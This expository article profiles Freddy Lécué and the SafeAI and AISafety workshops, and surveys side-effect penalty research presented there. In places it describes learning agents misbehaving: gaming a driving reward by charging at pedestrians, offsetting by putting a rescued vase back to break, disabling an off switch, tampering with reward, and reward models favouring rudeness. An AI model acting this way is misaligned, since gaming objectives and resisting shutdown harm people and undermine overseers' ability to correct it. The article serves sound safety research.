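# Freddy Lécué and the SafeAI and AISafety workshops

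## What were the SafeAI and AISafety workshops for?

Freddy Lécué is an artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who works on explainable AI, methods that let people understand why an AI system gave a particular output. In August 2019, when he was at the technology company Thales in Canada, he and seven others organized AISafety, a two-day workshop in Macao on AI safety. They also edited its papers, published as Espinoza, Yu and colleagues (2019), *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*.

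SafeAI, the older of the two workshops, first met in Honolulu in January of the same year. Four of AISafety's organizers also organized SafeAI, but Lécué did not. Both workshops aimed to bring together engineers who certify cars, aircraft and industrial plant as safe, and researchers who study what a learning system may do when its objective is wrong.

### Conferences, workshops and proceedings

Each workshop was part of a large general conference on AI. SafeAI met at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI says the conference is meant to promote AI research and foster exchange across the whole field. AISafety met at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). *IJCAI 2026* (2026), by the German computing society Gesellschaft für Informatik, describes IJCAI as the world's oldest AI conference.

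Researchers present finished results in the main programme of such a conference. A workshop is a smaller meeting on one theme, held in the days just before or after. In its 2025 call for workshop proposals, AAAI describes an informal setting for roughly 25 to 65 people, usually lasting a day, with ample time for discussion. Anyone in the field may propose one. The conference chooses among the proposals and supplies rooms and logistics. The organizers do nearly everything else, including writing the call for papers, finding reviewers, picking the papers and running the sessions. IJCAI's 2026 rules divide the work similarly and ask for two to four organizers. AAAI discourages teams of more than five, so AISafety 2019, with eight organizers, had an unusually large committee by these later standards.

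AAAI no longer publishes workshop papers and leaves organizers to find another outlet. SafeAI and AISafety used CEUR Workshop Proceedings, a free online series. Under the terms of AISafety 2024, two or three reviewers read each paper, and they know who wrote it unless the authors choose to hide their names. Authors keep the copyright under a licence that lets anyone reuse the work with credit, and nobody can withdraw a paper after publication. The organizers also welcomed papers that IJCAI had not accepted, so publication in the workshop proceedings is a weaker sign of quality than publication in the main conference.

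In 2019, authors had until 18 May to submit to AISafety and were due an answer by 7 June. The proceedings went online on 30 July, twelve days before the workshop opened, so they include what people planned to present but not the debate that followed.

### Two approaches to safety

Safety engineering means finding the hazards of a technical system, reducing their risk and showing that the remaining risk is acceptable. An engineer first lists the ways the system could hurt someone and rates each by how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. For each serious hazard, the engineer writes a requirement, designs the system to meet it, and tests the design against that requirement. The engineer then assembles the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use, which is called safety assurance. An assessor may check the result against a standard, such as ISO 26262 for the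 electronics of road vehicles. This process depends on someone being able to specify what each component should do in enough detail to check that it does it.

At these workshops, "AI safety" meant research on preventing harm from AI systems, from present machine learning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI able to do most intellectual tasks that people can do. In 2019 much of this research started from the system's objective. A learning agent tries to maximize the score its designers specified, which may differ from what they intended. If the score omits something people care about, the agent may damage it in doing so. Researchers call such damage a side effect. They also asked whether people could still correct or stop such an agent, and whether methods that work on today's systems would work on more capable ones.

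Automatic braking for pedestrians shows where the engineering approach becomes hard to apply. An older design might use radar and brake if an object ahead is less than a set number of seconds away. An engineer can state that rule as a requirement, read the code that implements it and test it at the threshold. A newer design might instead use a neural network that learns to find pedestrians in camera images. The hazard is the same, and the requirement to detect pedestrians is still easy to state, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Developers instead collect labelled images, and training adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers mostly match the labels. The images take the place of the specification. If few of them show people pushing bicycles at night, the specification has a gap that no document records.

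An engineer can't find the hole by reading the weights, since no single weight corresponds to a rule. Testing helps, but it takes many encounters. Suppose the detector gets through *n* independent test encounters without missing anyone. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The engineer can then be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million encounters without a miss, and the result holds only for roads that resemble the test roads. Retraining on new images changes weights throughout the network, so strictly the engineer has to start the count again.

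A miss of this kind is also not a fault in the usual sense, because no part has broken and no programmer has made a mistake. Safety engineers knew about the problem, and in January 2019 the international standards body ISO published a specification, ISO/PAS 21448, on road vehicle hazards that arise from the limits of a function working as designed.

The other approach has more to offer once the network also decides how to drive. If developers train it with a score that rewards short journeys and penalizes collisions, it might learn to drive straight at people because they jump back. The car would then score very well, since it hits nobody and arrives early. A perfect pedestrian detector would not prevent this, and might even make the tactic work better. The developers have to fix the objective, and testing whether the car meets that objective would not reveal the problem.

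In their call for papers, the organizers of AISafety 2019 wrote that the technical foundations and assumptions of traditional safety engineering "are inadequate" for systems in which machine learning acts on the physical world with growing autonomy, but they did not argue the point there. The organizers of WAISE, a workshop on AI safety engineering that met in Finland a month later, wrote more mildly that current safety engineering and legal mechanisms "need to be revisited". The pedestrian example fits the milder wording better. Hazard analysis and the demand for evidence still apply to a machine-learned component, but the step from a requirement to a specification that someone can check fails. That difficulty has lasted. The organizers of the *1st International Workshop on Assuring AI-Enabled Distributed Systems in Safety-Critical Domains*, which met in València in September 2026, still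 wrote that traditional methods often do not apply directly.

### What the organizers asked for

The organizers of the first SafeAI opened their call by saying that safety should be part of an AI system's design, not an option. They argued that levels of safety, ethical standards and degrees of liability vary, so designers face trade-offs that must be judged on technical and ethical grounds together. They also wanted to bridge the gaps between short-term and long-term issues, idealistic and pragmatic solutions, operational and policy issues, and industry and academia.

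The AISafety call, seven months later, did not repeat the four pairs. Its organizers observed that people were losing their place in the control loop of intelligent machines, and they asked contributors to connect the safety problems of present systems with research on more capable future ones, up to AGI. This restated the short-term and long-term pair, the most ambitious of the four. A carmaker and a university can work on the same detector, but it is less obvious what the maker of a braking system and an AGI theorist could learn from each other.

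Both calls set out guiding questions, eight for SafeAI and ten for AISafety. Most are broad, such as what existing methods for AI safety achieve and where the gaps are, how to build software architectures that people can trust, what industry has learned, and how to characterize a system by its risks. In a more specific question, the organizers asked how measures of a system's capability and generality affect its level of risk, and how to trade these off against performance. Generality is awkward for safety engineering, which judges a system for a stated use, because a more general system has no short list of uses. AISafety added two questions, on how to evaluate AI safety and on how ethics, explainability, transparency and accountability contribute to it. It also replaced a question about making systems "more ethically aligned" with one about whether engineers need to specify "bounded morality",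 a phrase the organizers did not define in the call.

The topic list shows the intended mixture most clearly. AISafety 2019 had eighteen topics in a single list without headings. Seven come from the world of safety engineering:

- safety in the architecture of AI-based systems
- continuous verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification suits the use
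- monitoring and adapting a system while it runs
- accountability and liability
- safe interaction between people and machines
- standards and certification
- experience with safety-critical systems in industry, health, cars, robotics and infrastructure

Eight belong to AI safety research, in several cases under names already common there:

- negative side effects
- oversight, including corrigibility (a system lets people correct it) and interruptibility (people can stop it without its learning to avoid being stopped)
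- reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by means its designers did not intend
- loss of values, together with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something new
- confidence and distributional shift, the problem that conditions in use differ from those in training
- self-explanation and transparency
- scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people cannot check piece by piece
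- the safety of AGI

The remaining topics (explainable AI, platforms for evaluation, and education) could belong to either group. The division is not sharp for the other topics either. For example, a safety engineer would immediately recognize distributional shift, which is the problem of the cyclist at night.

SafeAI's list in January 2019 also had eighteen topics, and seventeen of them were the same. The other topic was "effect of uncertainty in AI safety" for SafeAI and explainable and interpretable AI for the first AISafety workshop. The organizers of SafeAI 2020, who called AISafety their "sister" workshop, went back to uncertainty. Explainability was Lécué's own field, but the calls don't show who added it to AISafety's list.

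The organizers expected friction between the two groups. In their opening slides for SafeAI 2020, *The AAAI-20 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) warned that one could probably criticize any paper harshly, since with so many perspectives present, every author was likely to have missed some important issue. They asked for constructive discussion and said that the AI safety community had to be "voraciously interdisciplinary" to be useful. AISafety also made room for discussion by having first-day speakers give short pitches and then join a common panel, instead of giving full-length talks.

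### The editions

The workshops' stated aims barely changed over the years. *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a summary of that year's meeting, lists the eight questions from 2019 with little changed except "trustable" to "trustworthy". *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps all ten of AISafety's earlier questions and adds an eleventh, on safeguarding generative AI and large language models. The organizers may have thought that none of the original questions had been settled, or they may have seen no need to rewrite the text.

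The table lists the editions of both series. The AISafety dates up to 2023 come from *Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety)*, a page of the computer science bibliography dblp, and the others come from the organizers. SafeAI's third and fourth editions are inferred from the organizers' count of the 2023 meeting as the fifth.

| Year | SafeAI (with AAAI) | AISafety (with IJCAI) |
|---|---|---|
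| 2019 | Honolulu, 27 January | Macao, 11–12 August |
| 2020 | New York, 7 February | Online instead of Yokohama, January 2021 |
| 2021 | Third edition | Online, August |
| 2022 | Fourth edition | Vienna, 24–25 July |
| 2023 | Washington DC, 13–14 February | Macao, 21–22 August, jointly with a workshop on safe reinforcement learning |
| 2024 | None found | Jeju, South Korea, 4 August |

SafeAI seems to have stopped after 2023. The series website, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, lists no later edition, and AAAI's workshop lists for 2024 and 2025 do not include SafeAI. IJCAI's 2025 workshop list does not include AISafety either. The workshop numbering in these lists has a few gaps, so a 2025 edition of either series is unlikely but possible. A 2025 workshop also called SafeAI was held alongside a conference on uncertainty in AI, but it was not part of this series.

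There is no sign that either workshop ran in 2026, though that is not firm proof that neither did. Both conferences still covered AI safety. IJCAI's August 2026 programme included a first workshop on "Safe Physical AI", and in January AAAI had given AI alignment a special track in its main technical programme (AAAI, 2025).

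## What part did Lécué have in them?

Lécué helped organize only one of these eleven meetings, AISafety 2019. The organizers listed him in their call for papers as "Freddy Lecue, Thales, Canada". All eight organizers also wrote the preface to the proceedings, *The IJCAI-19 workshop on artificial intelligence safety (AI Safety 2019)* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019). No known list of SafeAI organizers includes him.

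### The work of the committee

*The AAAI-21 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI 2021)* (Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the workshop received 44 submissions and accepted 13 full papers, one talk and 11 posters. All eight organizers of that edition also sat on the program committee, which reviewed the submissions. Each session had a chair and discussants who criticized the papers. The organizers of AISafety 2019 probably had a similar workload, since that workshop had similar reviewing rules and the same mix of short pitches and panels.

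How Lécué and the other seven divided the work is unknown. The only task attributed to a named person is a small one. José Hernández-Orallo, of the Universitat Politècnica de València, sent the finished proceedings to the publisher on 23 July, according to Espinoza and colleagues. Lécué is seventh in the call's list of organizers and fourth in the proceedings' list of editors, but the change is unexplained and is too little evidence to draw conclusions about his role. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, which sponsored the workshop, credited a committee "including" Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in its *AISafety workshop at IJCAI 2019*. Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at Cambridge, so CSER had its own reason to name him, and the wording doesn't show that the others did less.

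Lécué was also first author of a paper on transfer learning in IJCAI's main programme that year, according to ML Anthology's list of his publications, *Lecue, Freddy*. It is not known whether he chaired a session at the workshop or attended it.

### Who stayed and who left

Seven of the nine people who organized the two 2019 workshops organized again in 2020. The other two were Lécué and Han Yu of Nanyang Technological University. The table compares the five editors listed in *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) with the committees in the next three calls.

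| Organizers | SafeAI 2019 | AISafety 2019 | SafeAI 2020 | AISafety 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espinoza, Hernández-Orallo, Huang, Ó hÉigeartaigh | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Castillo-Effen | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Chen, Mallah | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lécué, Yu | no | yes | no | no |
| McDermid | no | no | yes | yes |

The two series had overlapping but separate committees in 2019 and a single team of eight by 2020. Cynthia Chen of the University of Hong Kong and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute started with AISafety and then joined SafeAI too. John McDermid, a professor at York, joined both committees after the Macao workshop, where he was first author of the invited paper, according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019*. Papers for SafeAI 2020 were due on 20 November 2019, so the new team was in place about three months after Macao.

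Lécué was the only one of AISafety's eight organizers who worked for a company. At SafeAI 2019, the only organizer from a company was Mauricio Castillo-Effen of the aerospace and defence manufacturer Lockheed Martin, and in 2020 he was the only company employee on each committee. The organizers may have wanted one member from industry and chosen whoever was available, but this is a guess based on the committee lists. Neither Lécué nor the others seem to have given a reason for his departure. He did not return, and dblp credits him as an editor of the AISafety proceedings only in 2019.

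Lécué is not on SafeAI's later committees, up to the one in which four organizers worked under a separate steering committee. Judging by the program committees listed in SafeAI's *Organizing Committee* and in the 2021 summary, he did not review for SafeAI in 2020 or 2021 either. He may have reviewed for another edition, but there is no sign of it.

His own biographies don't settle whether he helped organize SafeAI. The one for AAAI's 2023 tutorial *On Explainable AI* lists workshops on "semantic cities" between 2012 and 2015, but neither SafeAI nor AISafety. He certainly helped organize AISafety, so the omission of SafeAI is weak evidence. The text also looks old, because it still gives smart cities as his current research field. He was a regular at AAAI, the conference that hosted SafeAI. He had two papers there in 2019 and taught a tutorial on 3 February 2021, five days before that year's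 SafeAI. Someone who remembers him from AAAI could easily connect him with SafeAI instead of AISafety.

### Why critical systems need explanations

Lécué came to AI safety from knowledge representation, the branch of AI that stores facts in a form a program can reason with. He received his doctorate in 2008 and worked at the telecoms company Orange, the University of Manchester, IBM and Accenture. Many of his early papers were about ontologies, formal descriptions of the things in a domain and how they relate. In January 2019, seven months before AISafety met, he became chief AI scientist at CortAIx, a new Thales research centre in Montreal. He was also a research associate at Inria, the French national institute for computer science.

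Thales makes defence, aerospace and transport systems, and Lécué took one of his examples from defence. In the abstract of a 2021 talk on his speaker page, *Freddy Lecue*, he described a system that recognizes an object as a naval or land mine (he wrote "warfare mine") by comparing it with similar observations. The system may be right, but it can't give a reason that a person could use, because it has no common sense knowledge about mines. An operator deciding whether to approach the object has only a label and perhaps a confidence score.

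Lécué set out the general argument in *On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI* (2019), which was still under review the week before the workshop. He wrote that explanations can help engineers debug a system and help users decide in real time whether to follow a recommendation. Both uses matter most in critical systems, where a wrong answer is expensive or dangerous. He expected explanations to raise users' trust and thought industry would not adopt machine learning at scale without them.

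Most of the explanation methods then available ranked the inputs by how much each one contributed to the output. For an image, the result was often a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered most. On the mine, such a map might highlight a row of bumps, but the operator would have to work out what the bumps are and why they matter. Lécué objected that these methods stop at correlation and "do not represent any logic of the learning task".

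His remedy was the knowledge graph, a store of facts in which each link between two things has a stated meaning. A graph might record that contact mines have horns and that pressure on a horn sets off the charge. If a system can match the bumps in the image to the horns in the graph, it can give the operator a reason in familiar terms. In the 2021 talk, Lécué presented a working system that combined machine learning with a graph of 4,233,000 entries.

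A graph can supply a sensible reason for calling something a mine even when the network relied on something else, such as the colour of the seabed in its training images. The operator would then trust the system more because of a false explanation. Lécué partly anticipated this problem. He complained that existing explanations of neural networks were "artificially built", and he wanted new kinds of network with explanation designed in, which he presented as an opportunity for research rather than something he had achieved.

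His argument was also about adoption at least as much as about harm, and what encourages adoption does not always reduce harm. A good explanation makes a system safer by helping users reject bad recommendations, but one that merely persuades will get an unsafe system into use sooner. The industrial cases in his AAAI tutorial, *On Explainable AI* (2021), show that his interest extended beyond safety. Obstacle detection for autonomous trains and medical diagnosis bear directly on safety, while flight delays, expense claims and credit decisions mostly do not.

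Explanation has a more modest place in a paper Lécué later wrote with engineers, as the fourth of six authors. In *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022) described how to build a machine-learned component for a critical system, from specification through data, training and testing to deployment. They suggested treating the training data as detailed requirements, which is one answer to the missing specification of a pedestrian. They also warned that a valid test might need millions of samples in the worst case. To keep testing manageable, they would restrict the component to an operational design domain, a stated set of conditions such as certain roads and weather. In their process, designers decide whether the model needs to be explainable at all, and evaluators may then measure explainability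 alongside accuracy. In a 2019 talk, Lécué had singled out explanation as a strong requirement for critical systems.

The first author, Juliette Mattioli of Thales, had given an invited talk at SafeAI 2021 with Rodolphe Gelin of Renault. That is the closest known connection between SafeAI and Lécué's work.

### Did he bring explainability to the workshop?

Lécué may have influenced the call for AISafety 2019, which listed explainability, his main research interest, as a topic and mentioned it in a question. The calls for SafeAI 2019 and 2020 did neither.

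This makes him a good candidate, but three other people joined the committee at the same time, and any of the eight could have proposed the change. A non-specialist could also have thought of it, because explainability was already popular. Lécué wrote in 2019 that it was gaining more traction than other long-standing questions in AI. SafeAI's first call had also listed "self-explanation, self-criticism and the transparency problem", so the subject was not entirely new to the organizers. The new question was also broad, with explainability as only one of four features.

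The organizers of AISafety 2020 and 2021 kept both the topic and the question after Lécué had left. They most likely reused the previous text of each series. The same eight people issued the calls for SafeAI 2020 and AISafety 2020 within months of each other, but included explainability only in the AISafety call. A grammatical slip in the question ("How do AI system feature") also survived from 2019 to 2021. Whoever wrote the question, its survival is poor evidence that anyone was attached to it. The organizers did not give explainability its own session in Macao either, though one paper there dealt with it.

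### Explaining what a system is trained to want

Lécué's later research came closer to the other half of the workshop's programme, the problem of systems with the wrong objective. While he was still at Thales, he and Bewley looked for objectives that people could read (Bewley and Lecue, 2021, *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*). They used a method in which a person is shown pairs of behaviours and picks the better one in each pair. An algorithm uses these choices to infer a reward function, the score that the agent then learns to maximize. Earlier researchers had used neural networks for this function, which made it hard to check whether the score matched what the person wanted.

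Bewley and Lécué used a tree instead. At each fork the algorithm compares one number, such as speed, with a threshold, and each branch ends in a fixed reward. If the agent spends *nₓ* time steps in branch *x*, where the reward is *rₓ*, the estimated value of its behaviour is the sum of *nₓrₓ* over all branches. If the developers of the car that drives at pedestrians had learned its score this way, they might have found a branch with a high reward for moving fast towards a person at close range, and corrected it before the car drove anywhere. In tests on four standard problems, with simulated and human choices, the method learned suitable rewards from few comparisons, with some failures. It suits problems with a modest number of meaningful measurements, because a tree of thresholds on single pixels would be as hard to read as the network it replaced.

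Lécué left Thales in August 2022 to become an AI research director at the bank J.P. Morgan in New York. He still gave J.P. Morgan as his affiliation in late 2024, and no later move is known. ML Anthology lists five of his co-authored papers from 2025 and none from 2026. Their subjects include detecting false statements by language models and the traces that remain after a model has supposedly unlearned some of its data. In 2019 he had counted generalized linear models among those that are interpretable by design. In 2024 he co-wrote "Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?", about one of the best-known types of generalized linear model.

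The 2025 paper that bears most directly on AI safety concerns reward models, networks that score a language model's answers so that developers can train it towards what people prefer. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) studied why a reward model scores one answer higher than another. They had GPT-4o rewrite the higher-scoring answer to make it worse, and the lower-scoring one to make it better, in each of 15 respects, such as harmlessness, clarity or relevance. They then checked whether each rewrite reversed the ranking. A reversal suggests that the model relies more on that quality than on those whose rewrites left the ranking unchanged. Rewriting either answer could reverse the ranking in 69% of comparisons on a dataset about harmlessness, 80% on one about helpfulness and 33% on one with much longer answers. Two simpler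 ways of rewriting never exceeded 26%. The method also showed that reward models sometimes favour rudeness. When the researchers inserted "the hell" into 110 polite replies, the weakest of five reward models scored the rude version higher 75% of the time, and the two strongest did so 30% and 15% of the time.

Two reward models can also score the same answer higher because of different features. In one example, both gave the higher score to an answer that withheld private information about the owner of a phone number. Judging from the rewrites, one model's score seemed to depend on the sensitive content and the other's mainly on the manner of the reply. Both models would have passed a test that used only the original pair of answers. A language model trained with the second might learn to reply politely without protecting private information.

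The explanations depend on GPT-4o changing only what it is asked to change, but a rewrite for harmlessness may also alter tone and length. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that a flip may not exist for every comparison. They tested models with up to 8 billion parameters. They suggested adding the rewritten answers, with correct labels, to the training data of future reward models, but had not yet tried it.

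## What was presented at the workshop he co-organized?

The first day of AISafety 2019 covered general topics and included pitches and joint panels. The programme on dblp lists one invited paper, thirteen papers in four sessions, and seven posters. McDermid's invited paper comes first, but the University of York's event notice, *AI Safety 2019* (2019), lists his talk on the second day.

The sessions covered safe learning (two papers), reinforcement learning (four), autonomous vehicles (three), and value alignment, ethics and bias (four). Topics ranged from adaptive clinical trials to how people judge moral decisions in driving dilemmas. One poster dealt with wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward signal, and another with system testing. The work dates from 2019, and the reinforcement learning experiments described below used agents in tiny grid worlds. They are still useful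 for the problems they exposed, but not as a guide to what AI can do now.

### Penalizing side effects

Two papers in the reinforcement learning session proposed general remedies for side effects. Amodei, Olah and colleagues had already described the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They pointed out that a painting robot and a cleaning robot have different tasks but should both avoid knocking over furniture. They also argued that the world is already fairly good by human standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. If so, a designer might be able to penalize change itself instead of listing everything an agent should leave alone.

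The designer then has to decide what to compare the world with, and how to measure the difference. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, treated these as separate choices. At each step their agent receives

*r* − *β* · *d*(current state; baseline state)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and *β* sets the weight of the penalty. One possible baseline is inaction, meaning the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. Their measure *d*, relative reachability, is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach other states:

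*d* = (1/*N*) · Σ max(*R*(baseline; *s*) − *R*(current; *s*), 0)

The sum runs over all *N* possible states *s*. In the simplest version, *R*(*x*; *s*) is 1 if the agent can get from *x* to *s* and 0 if it can't. A discounted version gives less weight to states that take longer to reach.

Suppose an agent has to get from A to B, and a vase stands on the direct path. There are four states, since the agent is at A or B and the vase is whole or broken. If the agent does nothing, it stays at A with a whole vase and can reach all four states. If it walks around the vase to B, it can still reach all four, so *d* = 0. If it walks through the vase, it can reach only the two states with a broken vase. It has lost two of the four, so *d* = ½.

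If the reward is 10 for the direct path and 8 for the slower one, an agent with no penalty takes the direct path and breaks the vase. With *β* = 6, the direct path is worth only 10 − 6 × ½ = 7, so the agent walks around the vase instead. It does the same for any *β* above 4.

Too large a weight can instead stop the agent from doing its task. Krakovna and colleagues gave the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. If the omelette earns 10 and breaking the eggs also gives *d* = ½, the agent will make the omelette only if *β* is below 20. With any weight between 4 and 20, the agent therefore spares the vase and still makes the omelette.

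The penalty also grows with the damage. With two vases and nothing else in the world, breaking one gives *d* = ½ and breaking both gives ¾. An older measure depended only on how hard it was to return to the baseline state, so breaking one vase got the same penalty as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a box that blocked the agent's way. The agent could push the box into a corner, where it would be stuck, or take a longer path and push it somewhere recoverable. Neither option let the agent restore the exact starting position, so the older measure gave both the maximum penalty and the agent chose the corner. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer path.

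The choice of baseline caused subtler problems. In a miniature sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carried a dish to a customer. When the researchers used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating it would be irreversible. The inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, fixes this because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But in another test the belt carried a vase towards a fall, and the agent earned a reward for lifting it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so keeping it intact counted as a deviation from the baseline, and the penalty continued for as long as the vase stayed intact. With discounted relative reachability, the agent lifted the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break, which Krakovna and colleagues called offsetting.

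Their solution was a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. Each action is penalized once, and undoing it later does not remove the penalty. To catch delayed harm, such as from placing a vase on the belt, the algorithm also works out what would happen if the agent did nothing further, both after taking the action and after skipping it. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests.

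The test conditions favored the method, though. For each world, the researchers tried eight values of *β* from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that performed best on a hidden score representing the designer's true preferences. A designer who had such a score could train the agent on it directly and would hardly need a penalty. The exact method also requires knowing how reachable every state is from every other, which the researchers acknowledged is impractical beyond grid worlds.

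### Keeping other goals within reach

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) replaced the ability to reach states with the ability to pursue goals. It generalized an early version of relative reachability, and Krakovna and colleagues then adopted its stepwise baseline.

In this method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not supposed to pursue. For each goal *i*, *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Rewards that come later count for less. The penalty adds up how much the action changes these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

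Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|

The algorithm divides this by the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), multiplies it by a weight *λ* and subtracts the result from the task reward.

The auxiliary goals do not have to include what the designers really want. A factory robot that breaks an expensive machine makes many goals harder to achieve, probably including the correct one, which its designers have not yet written down. If the robot leaves the machine intact, they can still correct its reward and get what they wanted. Turner and colleagues used randomly generated auxiliary goals, thirty by default, and found that five were enough to produce cautious behaviour.

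The penalty applies to gains in an agent's ability as well as losses. An agent can achieve nothing once its operators have shut it down, so disabling its off switch raises its ability to pursue almost any goal. If the penalty applied only to losses, the agent could disable the switch without incurring it.

The table gives the results in five grid worlds for an ordinary learning agent, an agent with relative reachability and one with AUP.

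| World | Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | fails | passes | passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passes | fails | passes |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

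These results are better evidence about the effects of the baseline and of counting gains than about whether to measure goals or states. Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability with the older inaction baseline and counted only losses. They expected it to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains as well.

The AUP agent in the table also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which it could still disable the switch, so it found little difference. In the paper's worked case, this comparison gives a penalty of 1, while a comparison with shutdown gives 1/(1 − *γ*), where *γ* is the discount factor for later rewards. The experiments used a *γ* of 0.996, which makes the second penalty 250.

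The penalty also applied when the agent completed its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue the auxiliary goals, and a task worth 1 earned it only 1 − *λ*. At the default *λ* of 0.67, the agent still gained 0.33 by finishing, but when *λ* was above 1, it never finished.

### Later criticism

At SafeAI 2021, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discussed the weaknesses of impact regularizers in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*. David Lindner had also co-written another paper in the Macao session.

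One objection is that doing nothing is not always safe. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its controller does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues had also noticed that if the baseline is a crash, the agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Lindner and colleagues considered finding safe baselines for such tasks an open problem.

The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive for good offsetting as well as bad. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not reduce the penalty. The designer wants an agent that undoes the by-products of its work but not the results, and neither baseline distinguishes between the two.

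A side-effect penalty also has to distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues imagined a chemical plant whose controller incurs a penalty for the mass of waste it releases. If one reaction produces a tonne of poison and another produces five tonnes of oxygen, with the same output, the controller will choose the poison. Changing the penalty's weight doesn't fix this, because a heavier penalty only shuts the plant down. The example is a little unfair to the two Macao papers, whose penalties track what the agent itself can still do rather than mass. But those penalties could also miss the harm, since a poisoned river may make little difference to what a plant controller can do. AUP can take the river into account if the designer picks auxiliary goals that involve it, but then the designer again has to specify what matters.

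The weight is hard to set in any case. Turner and colleagues had suggested starting with a large *λ* and lowering it until the agent became useful. Lindner and colleagues replied that the useful range may be so narrow that a designer would skip it. In the example above, if the omelette were worth only 2.4, the range would shrink from 4–20 to 4–4.8. A designer who lowered *λ* from 9 in steps of 2 would pass from 5, where the agent makes no omelette, to 3, where it breaks the vase.

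The most worrying objection for advanced AI is that better prediction makes a penalty for side effects less useful, although an agent needs good prediction to avoid side effects at all. In a chaotic world, almost any action eventually changes almost everything, including the weather. An agent that could foresee all this would incur a large penalty for every action, so it would either do nothing or need a penalty weight too small to prevent real harm. One proposal was to compare the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions, so that chaos from other sources averages out, but Lindner and colleagues knew of no working version.

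Researchers were still working on how to set the weight, *λ*, in 2026. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces AUP's *Q*-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts *λ* while the system runs, using conformal methods, which set thresholds from observed errors. This guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite number of observations. The method addresses the problem of tuning by hand, and its guarantee is closer to what a safety engineer would ask for. But a limit on the rate still allows some bad outcomes, any of which could be irreversible, and someone still has to decide which outcomes count as undesirable.

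### Evidence for a particular machine

In the invited paper, *Towards a Framework for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, McDermid, Yan Jia and Ibrahim Habli proposed using machine learning to supply some of the evidence for a safety case, the document in which engineers record a system's safety assurance. Engineers traditionally complete most of this document before the system enters service, but an autonomous system may then meet conditions they did not foresee, or behave differently as it learns. The proposal was meant to let engineers update the safety case as the system's behaviour changed.

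The framework thus uses both the engineers' analysis and data about the system to produce a safety case that can change over time. For a car that brakes for pedestrians, the engineers might initially assume that few people push bicycles across unlit roads. If the car's logs recorded many such encounters, they would have to revise the assumption and perhaps restrict where the car may drive. A drawback is that some of the evidence arrives only after people have been exposed to the risk. The learning method that analyses the data also needs checking, or the safety case will depend on another component that nobody has assured.

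This side of the field has since produced detailed guidance. In a later article, *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argued that autonomy does not overturn existing safety processes, but that engineers must supplement them, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Their position is milder than the workshop's call for papers. McDermid and Habli also co-wrote *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), which reached version 1.1 in July 2026.

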